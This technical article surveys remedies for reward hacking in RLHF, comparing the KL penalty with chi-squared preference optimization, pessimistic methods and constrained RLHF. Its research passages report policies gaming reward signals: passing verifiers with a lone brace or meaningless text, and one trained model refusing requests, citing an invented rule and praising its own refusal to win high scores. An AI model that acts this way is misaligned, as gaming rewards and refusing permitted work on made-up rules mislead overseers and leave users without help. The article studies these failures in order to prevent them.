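# Alternatives to the action-level KL penalty for preventing reward hacking in RLHF

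## What the KL penalty does in RLHF and where it falls short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward behavior that people can recognize as good but cannot write down as a formula. It helps make most chat assistants useful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites an early OpenAI result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

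The method usually starts from a model that already follows instructions after training on written demonstrations. Developers sample prompts, have the model write two or more responses to each, and ask people which response they prefer. Human raters are too slow and expensive to judge every response that the later training will produce, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the comparisons. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

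$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))\right)}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

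Training treats the score $\hat r$ as the goal, but it is a proxy reward, estimated from a finite set of comparisons. The true reward is what the designers want, which nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means optimizing the proxy reward until the true reward falls, and researchers often call it overoptimization when the proxy is a learned reward model. As Wang and colleagues explain, the optimization itself causes the problem because it shifts the policy toward high-scoring responses that look less and less like the ones raters compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model fitted to them will score length highly everywhere, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

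### The penalized objective

The usual defense is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model that training started from. Training maximizes the average, over prompts $x$, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

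To compute the KL divergence, one samples responses from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of each response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the reference policy gives a certain reply 1% of the time and the trained policy gives it half the time, with all other replies kept in proportion, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If the trained policy always gives that reply, the divergence is 4.6 nats. If the reference policy gave the reply only one time in a million, always giving it would raise the divergence to 13.8 nats, which is only three times as large even though the reply is ten thousand times rarer.

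A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert computes the KL penalty in a few lines of code: generate a response, score its tokens under both the trained policy and the reference policy, subtract one set of log-probabilities from the other, and sum the differences. The penalty is action-level because each term compares the two policies' probabilities for one action in one context, and the average is over the contexts that the trained policy reaches.

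The coefficient $\beta$ is the minimum gain in proxy reward that justifies one more nat of drift. For a fully flexible policy, the optimum is $\pi^\star(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$, which multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score. The 1% reply from the earlier example reaches even odds once its score exceeds that of the alternatives by $4.6\beta$, or 0.46 points when $\beta$ is 0.1. This holds whether those 0.46 points reflect real quality or an error in the reward model. The penalty therefore helps to the extent that the reward model's large errors are on responses the reference policy almost never gives.

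### Evidence from gold reward models

Measuring overoptimization requires the true reward, but collecting enough human labels costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score throughout.

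The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve $R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is the distance from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and so a later peak, and more comparison data also raised the gold score. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

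Where the peak lies as a function of the data is a question that Gao and colleagues left open, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have an answer for it. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats can raise the true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

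where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget thus grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. They picked the best of many sampled responses or reweighted the samples, but never trained a policy. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ selection for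 the same amount of optimization, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. They tested penalties of various sizes with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, having used no KL penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments. The penalty only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. At equal distance, the penalized runs earned more proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

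An early stop still helps if it comes before the peak. But choosing the right $\beta$ then requires knowing where the peak lies, and a developer who knew that could simply stop there. Gao and colleagues caution that they saw signs that the result depends on hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. In the discussion under the forum post that announced the work, leogao's *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers adds that they are less confident in this finding than in the others. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far the policy moves in each update, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

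The result has held up in at least one much more recent setting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with a language model as the judge. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on those scores and used these judges to supply the reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses directly, without reasoning first, agreed closely with the gold judge on held-out examples (0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against non-reasoning judges still ended in severe reward hacking, whatever the judge's size, with high scores from the training judge and falling scores from the gold judge, although the fall came later with larger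 judges.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then tried the KL penalty as a remedy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and similar reward hacking appeared at every weight. This result covers only one policy, one judge and that range of weights. A large enough weight would certainly have stopped the hacking, if only by holding the policy at its starting point. Their weights also are not equivalent to $\beta$ in the formula above, because their training objective averages the KL term over the tokens of a response and standardizes the rewards. In the RLHF experiments of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), by contrast, a KL penalty prevents most of the damage.

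In the same study, the Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge as the source of reward learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. The gold judge scored these outputs highly. A gold score is a proxy for the true reward and can itself fail under enough optimization, so a training method that scores well may have exploited a weakness in the gold judge.

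The KL penalty may do little to prevent reward hacking because it limits how much a policy changes, regardless of the direction. Gao and colleagues point out that KL includes changes unrelated to the reward, while a very small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially with little increase in KL. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can reach a huge proxy reward at a tiny KL with no gain in true reward.

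### Training runs without a KL term

Many developers have stopped using the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a large class of training runs in which a rule determines the reward. The rule might check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, and has no KL term. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway.

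*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the more fundamental reason for dropping the penalty when a rule assigns the reward. In RLHF, the reward model learns from responses written by the reference policy, and the penalty keeps the trained policy in the region where that reward model is accurate. A rule checks an answer the same way however unusual the text around it, so distance from the reference policy is no longer a sign that the reward may be wrong. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

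The practice is common but not universal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps that kept a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. By 2026, according to Lambert, the GLM-5 and Kimi teams had removed the penalty from their recipes for training agents. When Lambert's group trained terminal agents, a small KL term made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omitted it. Researchers have turned their attention to a different kind of drift, between the policy being updated and the slightly older copy that generated the training samples.

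This argument doesn't carry over to learned reward models, because it depends on a reward that stays accurate whatever the policy outputs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested this condition in mathematical reasoning by comparing a rule-based checker with language-model verifiers, using GPT-4o as an outside check. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts, because the policy had found that a single character such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text, could pass as a correct answer. The rule-based reward continued to agree with GPT-4o. Liu, Yu and colleagues did leave the KL term out of their main runs with learned judges, but their reason was that they had found no benefit from it.

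Rule-based verifiers can also accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites models that should infer a general rule from labeled examples but instead list each example's label, which satisfies a verifier that checks only the labels. The paper proves that no correction based on the verifier's feedback alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses. This limit applies to regularization toward a reference policy, because it adds no information about which accepted responses are wrong. The theorem concerns guarantees across every possible pattern of errors, so a KL penalty can still help when the reference policy happens to avoid the responses that the verifier wrongly accepts.

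### The parts of the penalty that critics would change

The KL penalty belongs to a family of penalties that apply a function to the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, average the result under the trained policy, and multiply by a constant. Critics have proposed changing both the function and the constant.

One weakness of the KL penalty is that it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model. The logarithm grows so slowly that a modest overestimate of a response's reward can outweigh the penalty, even when the reference model almost never gives that response. Huang and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared term, which grows in proportion to the ratio itself.

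Another shortcoming is the fixed trade-off between reward and distance. With a constant $\beta$, the policy can improve its objective by drifting further as long as the proxy reward rises fast enough, even after the true reward has begun to fall. Adaptive coefficients adjust $\beta$ to hold the KL near a target, but someone still has to choose the target. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) instead limit the proxy reward itself to the value beyond which raising it further does harm.

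## Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

For small changes in the policy, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence. It becomes much larger than the KL divergence when training greatly raises the probability of a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response one time in a million, and training raises that to 1% while keeping all other responses in proportion. The response is now 10,000 times more likely, which adds 1% of log 10,000, or 0.09 nats, to the KL divergence. The small loss of probability elsewhere brings the total down to 0.08. The same response adds 1% of 10,000 to the chi-squared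 divergence, for a total of about 100.

If the reward model overrates this response by 1,000 points, the expected proxy reward rises by 10 points with no gain in true reward. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty for this change is 0.008 points, while a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient is 10 points, which cancels the gain in proxy reward. If all other responses have equal scores, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective gives the overrated response almost every time, while the best policy under the chi-squared penalty gives it about 0.5% of the time.

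### How much reward error a policy can exploit

Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true reward, and let $\bar e$ and $\mathrm{sd}(e)$ be the mean and standard deviation of that error under the reference policy. A policy that moves away from the reference policy gains this much proxy reward from error alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)(e-\bar e)\right]\le \mathrm{sd}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

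The equality holds because the ratio minus 1 averages zero under the reference policy, so subtracting $\bar e$ changes nothing. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the factors' root-mean-square values. The root-mean-square value of the ratio minus 1 is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

In the example, the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, because it is 1,000 points one time in a million. The chi-squared divergence is 100, and its square root times the standard deviation gives a bound of 10 points, which is exactly what the policy gains. KL allows no such bound. If the reward model instead overrates a response with a probability of one in a trillion by a million points, the standard deviation is still 1, and a policy can still gain 10 points by giving that response one time in 100,000. The chi-squared divergence is again 100, but the KL divergence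 drops to 0.00015 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this failure. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. A policy can do this by giving the responses that score above a threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. The expected reward rises by about $c$, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. When the heavy tail comes only from error, these policies end up with no higher true reward than the reference policy. If the reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in expected reward.

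The chi-squared divergence closes this loophole only if the error has finite variance. Suppose the share of responses with an error above $t$ falls as $t^{-a}$. The same construction then has a chi-squared divergence of about $c^2t^{a-2}$. When $a=3$, the variance is finite and the divergence grows with $t$, but when $a=1.5$, the variance is infinite and the divergence shrinks to zero, just as KL does. A hard cap on the probability ratio would still help even then, because a policy that makes no response more than $k$ times as likely as under the reference policy can't raise the average size of the error more than $k$-fold.

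Current reward models show little sign of such heavy tails. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Their theorem proves only that bad policies exist at low KL, and they think training is more likely to end up elsewhere. The case for the chi-squared divergence in today's RLHF therefore rests more on ordinary reward model errors in regions with little data.

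### From DPO to chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which first circulated in 2024, build the chi-squared divergence into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

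$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+Z(x)$$

Every policy thus has an implicit reward function. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. For each preferred response $y_+$ and rejected response $y_-$, it minimizes the loss

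$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$.

Chi-squared preference optimization keeps this loss but replaces $\log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio, with $z+\log z$. By the same derivation as before, the best policy under a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$ satisfies $r=\beta f'(z)+Z(x)$. KL corresponds to $f(z)=z\log z$, with derivative $\log z+1$. Huang and colleagues add half the chi-squared divergence, $f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2$, with derivative $z-1$. The two derivatives sum to $z+\log z$.

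Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can assign some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation relating reward to policy then fails. The KL term prevents this because its logarithm falls to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. The term's weight can be arbitrarily small without changing the theoretical guarantee.

The method also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to the range $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$, where true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Without clipping, the difference could be very large for long responses, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Making each of 100 tokens 10% more likely multiplies the ratio by almost 13,800 but adds only about 9.5 to its logarithm.

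The mixed penalty puts a tighter limit on how much a policy can favor high-scoring responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal KL-penalized policy can make a response up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is $1+1/\beta$, or 11 times as likely.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The coverage coefficient of a policy, $C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, measures how well data from the reference policy cover the policy's responses. It equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1, so penalizing the divergence penalizes poor coverage. This is a form of pessimism, which scores a policy lower where the data provide little information about its reward.

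The Cauchy–Schwarz bound shows that the penalty is large enough to limit how much a policy can gain from error. The policy gains at most $\mathrm{sd}(e)\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the error $e$, and the penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$. The difference never exceeds $\mathrm{sd}(e)^2/(2\beta)$, however far the policy drifts. More preference data reduce the error and therefore this limit, which allows a smaller $\beta$.

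From this, Huang and colleagues prove that with $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi^\star$ is any policy one wishes to compete with, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Only the coverage of the comparison policy appears. If good behavior is already fairly common in the reference policy, a moderate number of comparisons is enough to find a policy nearly as good, even if the data hardly cover most other behavior. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

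The theorem has several conditions:

- The reference policy must have written the responses in the preference data, and the raters must follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy class must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty.
- Differences in implicit reward must stay below $V_{\max}$.
- The best choice of $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^\star}$, which nobody knows in advance. If developers choose $\beta$ without it, the bound grows with $C^{\pi^\star}$ instead of its square root.

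The Bradley–Terry condition matters because it rules out cyclic preferences. If raters tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must also tend to prefer A to C. Real preferences may be cyclic, and then there may be no best response. A common substitute goal is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of the winner alone is not enough to find it. They construct two problems in which the winner's probability ratio never exceeds 2, yet every algorithm is off by at least 1/8 on one of them, however much data it has. Showing that a policy is unbeaten also requires data about the opponents that might beat it. An iterative version of their method works under the stronger condition that, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as any other.

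### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with one prompt and four possible responses. The "safe" response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of $1/2$. The "good" response has a true reward of 1 and the "overrated" response has a true reward of 0, and each has a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The "poor" response also has a true reward of 0, and it has the remaining reference probability.

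With $n=10$, there is a 12% chance that neither the good nor the overrated response appears in the data. The comparisons then contain no information about which of the two is better, and the fitted reward model may swap their scores. The table shows the policies that result from this swap.

| Policy | Safe | Good | Overrated | Poor | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
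| KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.063 | <0.001 | 0.937 | <0.001 | 0.032 |
| KL, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.624 | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.184 | 0.335 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.723 | 0.002 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.364 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the KL-penalized policy gives the overrated response 94% of the time and loses nearly all its true reward, while the policy with the mixed penalty improves on the reference. But the two penalties differ in strength at the same $\beta$, and a KL penalty five times as strong also beats the reference. The highest true reward that any KL coefficient achieves here is about 0.335, compared with 0.373 for the mixed penalty at its best coefficient, near 0.14. Most of the gap at $\beta=0.1$ therefore comes from the KL penalty being too weak, and the mixed penalty's advantage shrinks to about 0.04 when both coefficients are tuned.

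Huang and colleagues argue that the advantage of chi-squared over KL grows with $n$. At $\beta=1/(2\log n)$, the KL-penalized policy splits its probability almost evenly between the safe and the overrated response. Smaller values of $\beta$ are worse, and larger values leave too much probability on the poor response. With the chi-squared term, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the safe response's reward of 0.5 shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

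In the four-response case, the KL penalty does better than this argument implies. At $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\log n$, it reaches a true reward of 0.470, against 0.497 for the mixed penalty at its best. Both approach 0.5, but the KL penalty's shortfall is about eleven times the mixed penalty's, up from 1.3 times at $n=10$. The claim that DPO fails for every $\beta$ depends on a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix.

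### Tests on language models

The paper's experiment is small. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and used GPT-4o to measure how often its summaries beat a baseline. They averaged the results over three random seeds and reported standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | Chi-squared win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
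| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual DPO setting of one epoch (one pass through the data) and $\beta=0.05$, the two methods are about equal. The chi-squared version degrades much less under longer training or a smaller $\beta$, although it still loses 8.5 points by the fourth epoch at $\beta=0.05$. Its policies stayed closer to the reference in KL at the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage again comes from a stronger penalty. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$, but little evidence that it raises the best achievable quality.

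The gain is also small in standard RLHF with a separate reward model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. The reference policy had a gold score of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 ± 0.27 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 ± 0.07 (medians and standard deviations over five seeds). The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, and much smaller than the 7.65 points that the KL penalty gained over no penalty. The clearer benefit of chi-squared may be that its results varied less between runs.

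Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested chi-squared preference optimization on larger models and proposed a rival, PEPO. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses to which all of them assign high probability. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose responses come from many language models, including GPT-4. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, chi-squared preference optimization beat the initial model in 70.7% of comparisons for Llama and 82.8% for Mistral. DPO with an added supervised loss, another remedy for overoptimization, reached 69.7% and 72.4%. PEPO did best, with 76.1% and 87.2%.

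These results come from each method's best epoch, so they do not show how quickly quality falls with further training. They do show that the chi-squared method can work when the reference policy did not generate the responses, a case its theorem does not cover. This case is common because developers often train small models on data from larger proprietary ones. PEPO's guarantee does not require the reference policy to have generated the responses, but it holds only for finite tables of prompts and responses, while the chi-squared guarantee covers general policy classes.

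### Is KL too weak?

Huang and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Later theory suggests a narrower conclusion, that a KL penalty is too weak when the reward estimate is not itself pessimistic and $\beta$ is small.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of one-step problem, with a fixed dataset from the reference policy. Its algorithm for KL subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimated reward and then applies the usual KL penalty. The dataset needs to cover only the best policy, and the amount of data required grows as $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, instead of the usual $1/\epsilon^2$. For penalties whose function $f$ has curvature above some fixed positive level, such as the chi-squared divergence,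 the paper achieves the same rate without an uncertainty term or any coverage condition. KL does not qualify because the curvature of $z\log z$ is $1/z$, which approaches zero as the ratio $z$ grows.

These rates measure error on the penalized objective (reward minus penalty), whereas the theorem for chi-squared preference optimization concerns the true reward alone. The fast rate also disappears when the penalty is weak. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, the error of a pessimistic KL method falls only as $\sqrt{SAC^{\pi^\star}/n}$ once $\beta$ drops below about that value. Here $C^{\pi^\star}$ is the largest probability ratio of the best policy, not the average. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better.

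*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by dropping the pessimism and using the estimated reward as it is. It still reaches the $1/\epsilon$ rate, even for general preferences. The proof relies on the fact that the best KL-penalized policy's probability ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. The data needed therefore grows with $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta=0.05$. The result for general preferences doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the target is the winner of a KL-penalized game in which every candidate policy has this bounded ratio.

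Pessimism can also be applied after training. Best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, leads to reward hacking when $N$ is large. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply a chi-squared penalty at this stage by randomly accepting or rejecting sampled responses with probabilities that depend on their scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while their method did not show this decline. They also prove that for any selection method there are cases where its true reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy. This matches the Cauchy–Schwarz bound up to constants, so better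 algorithms cannot remove the dependence on coverage.

Another option is to train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained with PPO on such a reward model resisted reward hacking without a KL penalty, while a policy trained on the ordinary proxy reward still needed one. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward ruled out some good policies.

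## Limiting the reward itself: constrained RLHF and later methods

Overoptimization begins at some value of the proxy reward, so a developer who knew that value could train the policy to reach it and stay there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024; first circulated in 2023) calls this value the proxy point. Its method, constrained RLHF, sets thresholds on rewards rather than on KL divergence. The best versions of the method still use KL divergence, but they minimize it while the rewards meet their thresholds.

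The method is designed for rewards that combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Developers often add the models' scores with fixed weights. Each score can stop tracking quality at a different point in training, so no single stopping time suits them all, and the best weights depend on how long training lasts.

Ordinary PPO training often has a constraint already, but on distance. Many implementations adjust the KL coefficient during training by the rule

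$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+\eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right)$$

where $K$ is the target KL and $\eta$ a step size. If the KL is 10% above the target, the coefficient grows by a factor of $1+0.1\eta$, and if the KL is below the target, the coefficient shrinks. The coefficient thus acts as a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on a constraint that training learns and that rises while the policy violates the constraint. Constrained RLHF applies the same mechanism to rewards.

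### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two proxy rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the reply in the original conversation, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the model's reply in the same category as the original, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used an evaluation score that averages six other text metrics, three for overlap with the original reply and three for diversity.

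To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, using five random seeds for each. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They measured this score 20 times per run, fitted a polynomial surface to predict it from the two rewards, and took the surface's highest point in the region with enough data. This gave proxy points of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

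These values differ from the peaks of the separate curves because the two rewards are correlated. Training on METEOR alone also changes the intent score, so each run follows one path across the surface. The peak of a run's curve is the best point on that path, but a better combination may lie elsewhere. The joint proxy point is a prediction, since no single run had reached it.

### Turning the proxy points into constraints

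The researchers compared three ways of using the thresholds with ordinary PPO:

| Method | Training maximizes | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with adaptive KL | Weighted sum of rewards | KL at or below a target |
| μ-PPO | Negative KL | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Negative KL | Each reward equal to its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at or below its proxy point, KL at or below a target |

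For μ-PPO, let $v_i$ be the policy's average score on reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ the proxy point. Training looks for a solution to

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sum_i\mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

The policy update treats the multipliers $\mu_i$ as fixed reward weights and takes a normal PPO step. Each multiplier then moves in proportion to the shortfall:

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\mu_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-v_i)\}$$

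Suppose the METEOR multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 10. If the policy averages 0.20 on METEOR, it is 0.03 below the threshold, and the multiplier rises to 0.8. The next policy update then puts more weight on METEOR relative to staying close to the reference policy. If the policy instead averages 0.25, it is 0.02 above the threshold, and the multiplier falls to 0.3, which shifts weight back toward staying close to the reference policy. If the average stays above the threshold, the multiplier reaches zero and METEOR drops out of the objective.

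After that, training on intent may still raise METEOR as a side effect. ξ-PPO deals with this by letting the multiplier go negative, so the policy loses reward for a METEOR score above 0.23. The researchers squash the multipliers into a fixed range (0 to 1 for μ-PPO, −1 to 1 for ξ-PPO) to keep noisy updates from producing extreme weights.

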